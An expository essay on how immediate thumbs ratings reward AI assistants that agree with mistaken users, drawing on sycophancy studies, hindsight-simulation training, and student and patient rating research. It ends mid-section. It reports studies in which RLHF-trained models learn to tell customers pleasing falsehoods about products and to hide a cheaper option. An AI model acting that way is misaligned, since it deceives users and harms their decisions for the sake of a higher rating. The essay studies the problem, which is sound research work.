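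Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, by contrast, kept rating the conversation above the baseline. Sharma, McCain and colleagues take this as a sign that users' sense of reality can be distorted without their noticing. Someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may never get the kind of feedback that a person soon gets after sending a hurtful message. Even a somewhat later rating may therefore not reflect factual mistakes.

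The researchers' two main cautions about the comparison are that users rate the whole conversation, so a rating may reflect something other than the distortion, and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer at the same moment. The second caution matters a great deal because the users in the two groups may differ. A person who treats Claude as an authority on their life might give a thumbs-up to almost anything it wrote, including a correction. In that case the higher ratings would be due to the kind of user who has such conversations, not to the answers.

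The classifier's categories also cover more than sycophancy. A user who asks for a message to an ex-partner may click thumbs-up because the assistant wrote one. The message could have been sensible, and the user may not have held any mistaken belief. The classifier also makes mistakes, and Anthropic used its own model to judge its own product, although the finding is unflattering to the company.

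Neither study measured thumbs ratings of factual corrections. Cheng and colleagues asked about moral conduct and used rating scales. Sharma, McCain and colleagues came closer with their category "potential for distorting reality", since their classifier counted failure to challenge significant factual errors. But it also counted invented statistics and overconfident predictions. It picked out conversations in which a correction was missing, so the ratings show that users were content without one. A direct test would take users who made the same factual mistake and compare the thumbs ratings of answers that corrected it with those of answers that didn't.

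### Who leaves a thumb

Users rated about 0.6% of turns in the tool for software developers described earlier, so a thumbs-up share covers a small minority of turns and can mislead. Suppose that 10% of the users who receive a certain correction resent it, and that 2% of these click thumbs-down. The other 90% are content, but only 0.5% of them click thumbs-up. The overall response rate is then 0.65%, close to the tool's, and 31% of the clicks are thumbs-down, about three times the share of users who resent the correction.

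The bias could equally run the other way if grateful users click more. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate exchanges that stand out as especially helpful or especially problematic, so its data probably contain too many of both. Rating a response from Claude also shares the full conversation with the company, without the user's name. Some people who have just discussed a marriage or an illness might prefer not to rate it for that reason, though Anthropic doesn't report whether this happens.

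The mix of rated conversations also changes over time. In the Claude data, the share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while software development's share of rated conversations shrank and several more personal topics grew. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest the mix may have shifted because models make fewer basic errors, so users complain about them less and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of those rated. A developer who compared ratings from the two years would then be comparing different users on different subjects.

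This also complicates another of their findings. In the topics with the highest risk of distortion, months with a larger share of the rated conversations also had higher rates of distortion. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is consistent with users seeking out such conversations, but both quantities rose over the year in the personal topics, and any two rising series will correlate. The researchers add that the same pattern could appear even if users disliked distortion in every topic, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

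### Evidence that users dislike agreement

Other research suggests that agreement can reduce users' trust in an assistant. Shapira and colleagues write that systems which rarely challenge mistaken premises feel less trustworthy, citing Carro (2024), Sun and Wang (2025), Bo and colleagues (2025) and Noshin and colleagues (2026). They mention this only in passing and give no effect sizes, so their claim can't be compared directly with the 6% to 9% gains in trust that Cheng and colleagues measured. It does mean that agreement doesn't always increase trust. Users also complained publicly about the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and some of the Chatbot Arena voters who seemed open to disagreement slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

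Tone may explain part of the difference. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, agreement in a neutral tone raised trust in the assistant's integrity by 0.61 points. A warm, friendly tone reduced that gain by 0.57, leaving almost nothing on the usual reading of these estimates. Participants may have found an assistant that was both approving and friendly a little insincere. But the confidence interval for the reduction only just excludes zero, and in their 2025 preprint Cheng and colleagues reported the same estimate for willingness to return and a slightly different one for trust. Tone made no significant difference to ratings of quality or to how strongly participants felt they were in the right.

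Whether people recognize the agreement as sycophancy probably matters more, and in the experiments they mostly did not. They called the agreeing assistant "objective", "fair" and "free from bias", and they mentioned objectivity about as often whichever assistant they had used. In the second experiment, those who saw their adviser as more objective were also more strongly influenced by its agreement. When participants were told that an AI had written the reply, they trusted it less and rated it lower than a reply they attributed to a person, but agreement shifted their view of the conflict by about as much.

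An assistant that takes your side in a quarrel with your sister might be right. You would suspect that it approves of everyone only after seeing it approve of several doubtful decisions, or of her side too. Long-term users can learn this, unlike people in a twenty-minute experiment. This could reconcile the two sets of findings, although Cheng and colleagues did not follow anyone long enough to check.

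The subject of the disagreement probably matters too. A programmer who accepts a wrong fix may find out as soon as the program runs, and will then think less of the assistant that approved it. The user who skipped the wedding can't test the advice this way and may keep thinking it was sound.

Users can distrust an assistant in general and still like a particular answer, because trust is a judgment about future use, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down reflects satisfaction with one exchange. They could therefore say in a survey that they want an assistant to challenge them, yet give higher ratings to answers that don't.

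Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, much as people lose trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere. Their live-chat experiment came close to testing this. After the ratings, they told every participant whether the assistant had been set up to agree or disagree and explained that its stance was not a real judgment of their conduct, but they did not ask participants to rate the assistant again.

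## Why a rating given at once misses the value of a correction

A correction usually burdens the user right away and helps them later, if at all. Before giving a rating, the user with the Tesla paragraph may feel a little foolish and sees that there is rewriting to do. The correction helps only if they believe it, change the paragraph, and show the review to somebody who would have noticed the wrong date. If all that happens, it saves them an embarrassment weeks after they rated the response.

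People often act on what an assistant tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the assistant's advice. It is less certain that they benefited. Right after the chat, they reported slightly lower well-being than the control group, and by the follow-up they were no better or worse off. The trial did not test corrections, and participants reported their own behavior, so it is only a caution that an uncomfortable conversation does not always lead to a later benefit.

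Recommender systems had this problem before chatbots did. Many people say they watch more television than they would endorse afterwards, so what they choose in the moment is a poor guide to what they value. The paper *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) proposes showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and asking how happy they are with them on reflection.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

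Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned this gap into formulas. The title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a variant of RLHF that the Princeton-led group proposes. They start with what the user gets out of an exchange once it is over:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N

Each r measures how good one later moment is for the user, given the state of the world and what the user does. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. N is how far ahead one looks.

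Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so it has to be estimated. In simplified notation, the two estimates are:

Foresight value: F(z) = average of U, with the state of the world drawn from the user's beliefs, b(s | z)

Hindsight value: H(z) = average of U, with the state of the world drawn from a separate model, P(s)

Here, s is the state of the world and z is the user's state of mind after reading the answer. Both estimates depend on z because it determines what the user does next. In the foresight value, z also determines what the user believes about the world. An answer can therefore raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision.

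In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. A purchase that fails the requirement counts as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable purchase as +1. One chatbot truthfully says that no set qualifies, so the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. Another falsely says that two of them qualify. If the customer fully believes this and buys the cheaper one, the foresight value is +1 and the hindsight value is −1. A customer who thinks the claim is only 80% likely to be true still expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from buying, compared with 0 from leaving.

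The same reasoning applies to the Tesla paragraph. A user who accepts the correction knows the paragraph needs rewriting, while a user who reads the agreeing answer thinks it is finished. Both may rate honestly, but their ratings rest on different beliefs about the paragraph. A user who saw the two answers side by side would judge both with the same beliefs, which is a reason to expect corrections to do better in pairwise preferences than in thumbs ratings, at least when the correction is convincing.

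Despite its name, the hindsight value is also a prediction, made by a "world model" that simulates what would follow from the user's decision. Liang and colleagues argue that this model doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. It isn't given the assistant's answer, so its errors don't depend on that answer, and the assistant can't raise its score by distorting the model's predictions.

They also prove that if a rater sees N steps of consequences, the remaining error in comparing two answers is at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a single step. With γ = 0.9, this limit roughly halves for every seven extra steps. Standard RLHF is the case where N is zero. The result assumes that the rater's choices follow the value of what they see, with some random noise. It is also of little use when the important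 consequence comes late, as it might for the user who skips a sister's wedding.

### What happened in the simulations

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated services, which sold household goods, recommended restaurants and advised on online courses. The assistant could see a table of three options, each with a price and eight features, and the customer had to ask about the features. Sometimes the table left a feature unspecified. Two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, played the assistant. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the judge and the world model.

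For standard RLHF, the simulated customer talked to two stores' chatbots and said which service was more satisfying. With hindsight simulation, the customer compared the two only after making a decision and learning something about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item met the requirement. Each service had 10,000 such comparisons for training and 1,200 scenarios for testing.

Training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, the score from −1 to +1 described above. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, ended with a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to +1, close to a perfect five stars. Its true utility was −0.71, so the average customer would have done much better to buy nothing. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was +0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12,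 when the researchers used the small assistant model itself to simulate the outcomes, which supports the argument that even a mediocre world model helps.

The pattern was the same with DPO, a method that trains directly on the comparisons without a reward model, and in the restaurant and course services. The hindsight-trained models also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although they were trained only on shopping. But the differences were small on a test of how much a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated preference, where lower is better. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.685, the standard RLHF version 0.700 and the hindsight-trained version 0.667.

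*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same group, examined what the immediately rated models had learned to say. The researchers varied whether the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted. When it did not, Llama-3-8B falsely claimed that it did in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature unspecified, these claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had weakened the link between what the model believed and what it claimed, without making it much more confused about the facts.

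These simulations test an extreme case of the conflict. A customer who can't inspect the goods has almost no way to notice a lie before rating, and the assistant is rewarded for accuracy only through the customer's satisfaction. Developers of commercial assistants use several other rewards, as the first section described, and their users can often check facts. The simulations show that immediate ratings can push an assistant towards pleasing falsehoods, but not how strongly this happens in commercial training.

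### What happened when people did the shopping

The researchers then recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They drew ten shopping scenarios at random from the test set and assigned 20 participants to each. Half of each group used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on partial hindsight.

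Participants saw a list of items with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature, ask about the price or make a decision. After deciding, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

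| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to +1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group and the spread that Liang and colleagues report. A developer who saw only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant, although its customers ended up much better off. Participants' ratings correlated significantly with their true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

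Buyers did not rate the honest assistant measurably lower, so this result doesn't quite show that users punish honesty. The honest assistant's advantage appeared only after buyers learned what they had bought. Simulated customers had a stronger immediate preference for the misleading assistant than real ones did, and training pushes a model toward whatever the rater prefers.

Several features of the study limit what it can show about corrections. Participants were spending imaginary money on televisions, and half of them finished within five minutes. The researchers had generated the assistant's replies in advance, so participants couldn't argue or ask follow-up questions. Reading that a television lacks 8K is also milder than discovering it at home. Most importantly, participants started with a requirement rather than a mistaken belief, so an honest reply could disappoint them but did not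 tell them they had been wrong.

The training used only a simulated judge. In a separate check, 30 people rated each of ten scenarios, and the judge's preference matched the majority's in all ten. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few. A judge that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 attempts.

### Second ratings of everyday chats

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a small field study in which eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension asked for ratings after a chat on a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, and again when a related email appeared, on average 44 hours later. Participants rated 71 of 182 conversations both times.

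Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down, and trust was the only dimension with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Accuracy ratings also fell in 20 of the 23 cases where they changed, but the overall difference was not significant. One participant had emailed ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence. The participant lowered the rating after a colleague pointed out that the policy was no longer in force, so an immediate rating alone would have counted the answer as a success.

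Eight participants are too few to support general claims, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one should have seen a problem coming. The repeated questions may have made people more critical, and one participant said the questions had made them more aware of how affirming the assistant was. High first ratings also tend to fall on a second look, because they have little room to rise. The study makes it plausible that later ratings differ from immediate ones in everyday use, but it doesn't establish how often the later ratings are more accurate.

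### The mistake that never happens

Waiting for consequences helps raters recognize an answer that wrongly agreed with them, because they eventually see the bad outcome. It helps much less with a good correction, because someone who is talked out of a bad plan never sees it fail. A user who goes to the wedding after all, for example, won't find out what five years of silence from their sister would have been like.

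| The correction was | The user | What the user sees later |
|---|---|---|
| Right | follows it | Nothing goes wrong, and there is no sign of what would have |
| Right | ignores it | The plan fails, as the assistant warned |
| Wrong | follows it | A sound plan never happens, and nobody notices the loss |
| Wrong | ignores it | The plan works, and the warning looks foolish |

Users therefore learn most about whether a correction was right when they ignore it. The most helpful corrections leave the least evidence that they helped, and wrong corrections that users believe leave just as little evidence that they were wrong. An assistant that discouraged everything users proposed would also avoid many bad ratings given in hindsight.

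In the shopping study, too, participants who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating. Someone who left because the assistant admitted that no television met their requirements never saw what a misled customer brought home. The average rating of the hindsight-trained assistant rose only from 3.69 to 3.71, while that of the other assistant fell by more than a point. The gap in hindsight ratings came almost entirely from people discovering bad advice rather than coming to appreciate good advice.

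Liang and colleagues report a failure that shows how an assistant can exploit a customer's ignorance of the alternatives. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so nothing in the outcome revealed the cheaper option. The researchers also tested "oracle" hindsight, in which the simulated customer gets all the outcome information, but a real user rarely learns how the alternatives would have turned out.

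Even a visible bad outcome may not change a rating if the user blames something else. In a study of Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues summarized about 50 cases in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs about reality and acted on them. The consequences included lost money and damaged relationships, yet most of these users still believed what the assistant had confirmed.

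### How many hindsight ratings would it take?

A developer could mix immediate and hindsight ratings. An invented example shows how large the hindsight share would have to be. Suppose that on a five-point scale, agreeing answers to mistaken users average 4.0 at once and 2.6 in hindsight. Corrections average 3.4 at once and 4.12 in hindsight. If a share p of all ratings comes in hindsight, the averages are:

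Agreeing answers: 4.0 − 1.4p

Corrections: 3.4 + 0.72p

The two averages are equal when 0.6 = 2.12p, so p is about 0.28. Agreeing answers get the higher average unless more than about 28% of the ratings are collected in hindsight. With 10% in hindsight, agreeing answers average 3.86 and corrections average 3.47, although the corrections are worth far more to the users.

In general, the threshold is the early lead of agreement divided by the sum of that lead and the later lead of corrections, so it depends heavily on the early gap. With the averages from the shopping study, the threshold is about 4.5%, because the immediate ratings were almost tied. Those averages compare two assistants, not agreeing and correcting answers, so the figure only illustrates how sensitive the threshold is to the early gap.

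The invented example also assumes that users eventually see how the correction helped them. If they never see the mistake it averted and corrections keep their immediate average of 3.4, the threshold rises to 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. A share that large would be hard to reach. Participants in the browser study gave second ratings to 39% of the recorded conversations, but they were paid and prompted by software. A later section discusses whether developers could get ordinary users to give second ratings. Teaching and medicine, where people also rate a service before its results are known, have more experience with this.

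### When a low rating is deserved

All of this assumes that the correction was good, but sometimes the immediate low rating is right. An assistant may change a date that the user had right, or respond to a request for a children's story about a talking car by pointing out an error in the car's model year. It may fix a date but forget to write the paragraph the user requested. A thumbs-down in these cases is useful feedback, and a developer who discounted every low rating of a correction would train the assistant to be wrong, pedantic or unhelpful.

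Unjustified corrections may not be rare, because most of what users say is presumably true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100 claims are false, and that the assistant disputes 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It then makes 8 justified corrections and 4.5 unjustified ones, so 36% of its corrections are wrong. Paid annotators seem to penalize at least some of these unjustified corrections, judging by the small gap for inappropriate pushback in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data.

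A hindsight rating would catch some of these errors, but a score alone still wouldn't give the reason for it. To tell these cases apart, a record of the rating would need to include more:

- **Whether the user was mistaken.** Someone other than the user has to check this, since the user's own belief is the thing in question.
- **What the user believed before and after the answer.** This separates users who don't believe the correction from those who accept it and object to something else.
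- **Whether the mistake mattered to the task.** A wrong year can spoil a literature review and make no difference to a children's story.
- **The reason for the score.** The form in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* already asks for one. The user who searched for a poster layout ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank, which separates a complaint about length from a complaint about content. A form for corrections could add "I don't think this is true".
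- **What the user did next, and how it turned out.** For a correction that the user followed, this should include some evidence about the alternative, such as the true specifications of the television they didn't buy.

A developer could collect most of this for the Tesla date, and a simulated shop supplies all of it automatically. The wedding is much harder, because nobody can observe both what happens if the user goes and what happens if they stay home. The best available evidence may be the user's view of the advice a year later, which is better informed but still only an opinion.

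## What student and patient ratings show when later outcomes are known

Universities and hospitals asked people to rate their services long before AI companies did. Students and patients often get things they don't want, such as a hard problem from a professor or a doctor's refusal to prescribe antibiotics. Many universities use the ratings in promotion decisions, and ratings can affect a doctor's income. Universities and hospitals also record later results, such as grades in subsequent courses or hospital readmissions, so researchers can compare immediate ratings with results that the raters could not yet know.

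### Professors' ratings and their students' later grades

This comparison works best when students can't choose their teachers, because otherwise the strongest students may pick particular professors. The US Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to sections of its compulsory courses. In *Does Professor Quality Matter*, Carrell and West (2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007, and focused on introductory calculus. Every section followed the same syllabus and took the same exam. Each professor marked one question for all students, so a generous marker couldn't favor their own class. All students, including those planning to major in the humanities, then had to take further courses that build on calculus.

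Carrell and West estimated each professor's effects on students' calculus grades and on their grades in the later courses. Professors with better student evaluations tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of +0.36) and worse in the later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth in the evaluations. The pattern held for all six evaluation questions in the analysis, including one about how much students had learned.

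Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have prepared students narrowly for it. Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus and worse later, perhaps because those professors kept closer to the tested material. Students with disappointing calculus grades may also have worked harder in the next course to make up for them, in which case their professors deserve less credit for the later grades.

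The effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores by about 5% of a standard deviation, well under one percentage point. Each professor's effect is an estimate, and the direct estimate of how the two effects vary together was negative but not statistically significant. Three of the six negative links between evaluations and later grades were significant only at the 10% level. In an earlier version from 2008, which covered all subjects, Carrell and West claimed only that evaluations are "poor predictors" of later achievement. The safest reading is that good evaluations at the academy did not indicate lasting learning, and in calculus they may have been a slightly bad sign.

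A second study, *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, working paper 2011, journal article 2014), found the same pattern at an ordinary university. It followed 1,206 students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. Bocconi randomly assigned them to a class for each compulsory course. The researchers measured how well each of 230 classes prepared its students for later courses, after adjusting for factors such as class size and the students' entry test scores. Students filled in the evaluations near the end of term, before the exam.

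| | US Air Force Academy | Bocconi University |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,534 | 1,206 |
| Who marked the exams | All calculus professors together | Usually the class's own teacher |
| Link between ratings and grades in the same course | Rank correlation of +0.36 | Ratings 0.24 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of teacher effect |
| Link between ratings and grades in later courses | Rank correlation of −0.31 | Ratings about 0.5 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of teacher effect |

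At Bocconi, a teacher in the middle of the ratings would fall to the 31st percentile if they were one standard deviation more effective. The same difference raised students' later grades by only about 1%. The link between ratings and current grades is harder to interpret than at the academy, because teachers usually marked their own students. To test whether students were simply compensating for earlier bad teaching, Braga and colleagues added each student's previous grades to the analysis. Their estimates of teachers' effectiveness changed little.

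### Why students might mark down a useful teacher

Braga and colleagues explain the result with a model of a student who dislikes effort. In simplified notation:

Grade: x = μ·h(e) + (1 − μ)·x₀

Satisfaction: U = x − e²/(2η)

Here μ is the share of teaching that aims at real understanding, and the rest is drilling for the exam. Drilling gives every student the same grade, x₀, without effort. Real teaching gives a grade h(e) that depends on the effort e the student chooses, and effort is easier for students with more ability, η. If the teacher shifts slightly from drilling to real teaching, the student's satisfaction changes in proportion to h(e) − x₀. Students therefore prefer the more demanding teacher only if their own work would earn them a higher grade than drilling does.

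The model predicts that able students will rate good teachers more fairly, and the Bocconi data fit this prediction. In classes where more than about 27% of students scored in the top quarter on the entry test, the ratings penalty for effective teaching was roughly a quarter of its overall size.

The model also assumes that students rate how the course felt to them and ignore what they will need later. To support this, Braga and colleagues matched the evaluations to the weather on the day students filled them in. Ratings were lower on cold and rainy days, though the questions concerned the whole course. They were also higher on foggy days, which is hard to explain by good weather improving people's mood. The weather result suggests that passing feelings affect ratings, but it is little evidence of whether students also consider the future.

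A correction from an AI assistant can require similar effort from the user, though users who find rewriting easy have less reason to mind it. Bocconi's effective teachers were demanding, but nobody recorded whether they corrected students more often, so the evidence is more about the effort that good advice requires than the discomfort of being wrong.

### Feeling that one has learned

Students may also misjudge a lesson when their learning is tested right after it. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared two ways of teaching the same material in an introductory physics course at Harvard. The Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning* describes the design. After 11 weeks of normal teaching, the researchers randomly sent half the class to a polished lecture and the other half to an active learning session, in which students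 work on the material themselves. In a later class the groups swapped. After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned and answered 12 multiple-choice questions.

Students felt they had learned more from the lecture, but scored higher after the active session. *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning*, an Australian National University blog post, summarizes the researchers' explanations: a smooth lecture feels easy to follow, beginners judge their own learning poorly, and students may take the struggle of active learning as a sign that it isn't working. The test came right after the class, so delayed consequences can't explain why students misjudged what they had just learned.

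Other comparisons of lectures and active learning show that this mismatch is common but not universal:

- In *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.
- Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomized tutorial groups to two versions of a workshop. The active version produced more knowledge and confidence but no better evaluations. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire.
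- *Using an ACTIVE teaching format versus a standard lecture format* found agreement among doctors in training. They rated the active sessions as more engaging, 4.78 against 3.80, and scored 11% higher on an immediate test. Some of the lecture groups had only four or five people.
- In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial that asked about the feeling of learning, medical students felt they learned more in the active session, the opposite of the Harvard result.

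The researchers in the medical school trial suggest that their students, who already had a degree and a year of medical training, may have been better at judging their own learning. This fits the Bocconi finding about able students, although the subject matter also differed. If they are right, ratings of corrections would be less reliable, because people who need a correction usually lack the relevant knowledge.

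Ratings may improve with experience. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that students come to like active learning once they see results, and that overall course evaluations rose in every Harvard course his group had converted to it. He gave no figures, and he led the change. One of his co-authors, Greg Kestin, now shows students the study's data on the first day of class. An assistant could likewise explain why it is raising an error, but the Harvard study didn't test whether such explanations change ratings.

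### Patients whose doctor disagrees with them

Medicine is closer to the case of a user whose assistant says no. A patient may arrive convinced that they need a drug or a scan, and a doctor who disagrees has to tell them. *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, a 2003 survey of 1,050 US doctors, cites earlier research suggesting that refusing requests lowers patient satisfaction. Its discussion adds that doctors may grant more inappropriate requests if they expect refusing to take more time and lower their ratings.

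*Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round*, an analysis of data from a hospital trial, reports how often doctors disagreed with patients whose ward round touched on a sensitive topic. Doctors had disagreed with 16.1% of the less satisfied patients and 6.6% of the more satisfied ones. About 75% of patients whose doctor disagreed with them were in the less satisfied group, compared with 52% of the others. After adjustment for other factors, disagreement was associated with 2.8 times the odds of low satisfaction (confidence interval 1.5 to 5.3).

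Nobody checked who was right, so this difference doesn't show that patients punish doctors for being right. The odds of low satisfaction rose almost as much, 2.4 times, when the patient disagreed with the doctor. Some of these patients were probably already unhappy with their care and argued because of it. Patients who knew less about their own treatment, or whose doctor showed less compassion, were also less satisfied, so part of the penalty for disagreement may come from poor explanation or a cold manner.

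Patients also differ in how they feel about refusal. In *Patient Expectations, Satisfaction and Perceptions of Specialization in Family Medicine* (2026), researchers in Türkiye asked people whether they would be pleased if their family doctor did not refuse their request for antibiotics. Those who disagreed had higher health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are weaker evidence than ratings given after a real refusal.

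### Patient satisfaction and later health

Most research on patients finds that satisfaction and good outcomes go together. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, a guide for staff who care for patients around surgery, cites a review of 55 studies by Doyle and colleagues. Better patient experience went with safer or more effective care in 77% of cases, had no association with it in 22%, and had a negative association in under 1%. These percentages presumably count associations, not studies, since one study in 55 would be nearly 2%. Satisfied patients were also more likely to follow their treatment plans and less likely to return to hospital.

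According to *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a literature review, patients who were satisfied with their hospital care and discharge planning had a lower risk of readmission within 30 days. Patients can tell on the day they leave whether somebody explained which pills to take and when to come back, and these explanations plausibly help keep them out of hospital. A rating can predict a later outcome when the rater can already see what produces that outcome and welcomes it.

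The best-known study to find the opposite was published by Fenton and colleagues in 2012. According to *Elements of patient satisfaction*, the most satisfied patients in that study had lower odds of an emergency visit, but higher odds of a hospital admission, higher spending on drugs and on care overall, and higher mortality. One interpretation is that doctors earned good ratings by granting requests for tests and treatments that did not help patients.

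But illness could also explain these results. Very sick people spend more, enter hospital more often and die sooner, and they may come to think well of doctors they see often. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* gives this explanation mixed support. In a national US survey of 10,157 adults, people with higher medical spending were more satisfied, as Fenton and colleagues also found. But people in better health were more satisfied too, which on its own would make satisfied patients likely to live longer. Differences in health could therefore bias the mortality finding in either direction, and it is too uncertain to show that pleasing patients harms them.

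The same problem affects the favorable studies. The *Primer* notes that researchers can't ethically assign some patients to be dissatisfied, so all of this evidence is observational. The teaching studies avoided a similar problem by randomizing who taught whom rather than satisfaction itself. Without a comparable design in medicine, it is hard to know whether satisfaction improves health or healthier patients are easier to satisfy.

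Sometimes ratings don't predict later outcomes. In *Examining the Impact of Patient-Reported Hope for Improvement and Patient Satisfaction*, a study of treatment for major depression, 79% of patients were initially satisfied with their clinician, but satisfaction with the clinician didn't predict their symptom scores after treatment.

### What carries over to AI assistants

Students and patients, like chatbot users, often know less about the subject than whoever they are rating, and they rate before any benefit arrives. The teaching studies suggest that a rating can be informative and still mislead, since students' evaluations correlated with grades in the current course. Similarly, a thumbs-up on the Tesla paragraph may be good evidence that the user got what they needed that afternoon.

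The medical results on treatment plans suggest that how a correction feels affects more than its rating. Advice helps only if people follow it, and patients who are satisfied with their doctor are more likely to do so. An assistant that corrects people considerately might therefore get better ratings and do more good. The Air Force Academy results do not imply that an answer is useful because it is unpopular.

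Ratings change professors and doctors much more slowly than they change a language model in training. A calculus professor may see a summary of student evaluations once a term, and is also guided by colleagues, a syllabus and a view of what students should know. In RLHF, even a slight preference among raters can affect many answers.

Participation is also lower among chatbot users, who rarely rate an answer, whereas Bocconi collected questionnaires from about 80% of enrolled students. Air Force students had to stay in the course and take the next one, so Carrell and West could see how even unpopular professors' students did. A chatbot user who dislikes a correction can close the window or ask another assistant. The developer may then get no rating and has no way to find out whether the correction was right.

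## How training on ratings increases agreement

If raters slightly prefer agreeing answers, training on their ratings can produce a model that agrees far more often than before. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically when this happens and when training instead reduces agreement. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. They then follow both groups through the two stages of RLHF, fitting the reward model and training the assistant.

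### From choices to scores

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and σ is the same function as in the regression on annotators' choices. If A's score is 0.2 higher than B's, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 55%. If it is 2.2 higher, the probability is 90%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

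The formula also works backwards. If raters prefer A to B with probability P, then:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A. For a preference of 55%, it is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

Many comparisons don't show whether annotators prefer agreement to correction. If annotators see two corrections of the Tesla date and prefer the shorter one, the reward model can learn that brevity helps, but not whether corrections beat agreement. A pair in which both answers accept 2008 doesn't show this either. Only a mixed pair, with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, can create a reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Mixed pairs were a small minority in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, so relatively few comparisons may determine the gap.

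Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, taken over pairs with one of each. Agreeing answers can therefore win most of these comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the comparisons, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of the corrections. Very consistent rejection of blatant falsehoods can outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

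Balancing the topics in a dataset does not remove the bias toward agreement, because raters may favor whatever position the user takes. They might reward a defense of a tax rise when the user supports it and an attack on the same tax rise when the user opposes it. A reward model trained on equal numbers of defenses and attacks would still learn to score agreement highly.

### From scores to answers

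In the second stage, the developer looks for a version of the assistant that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

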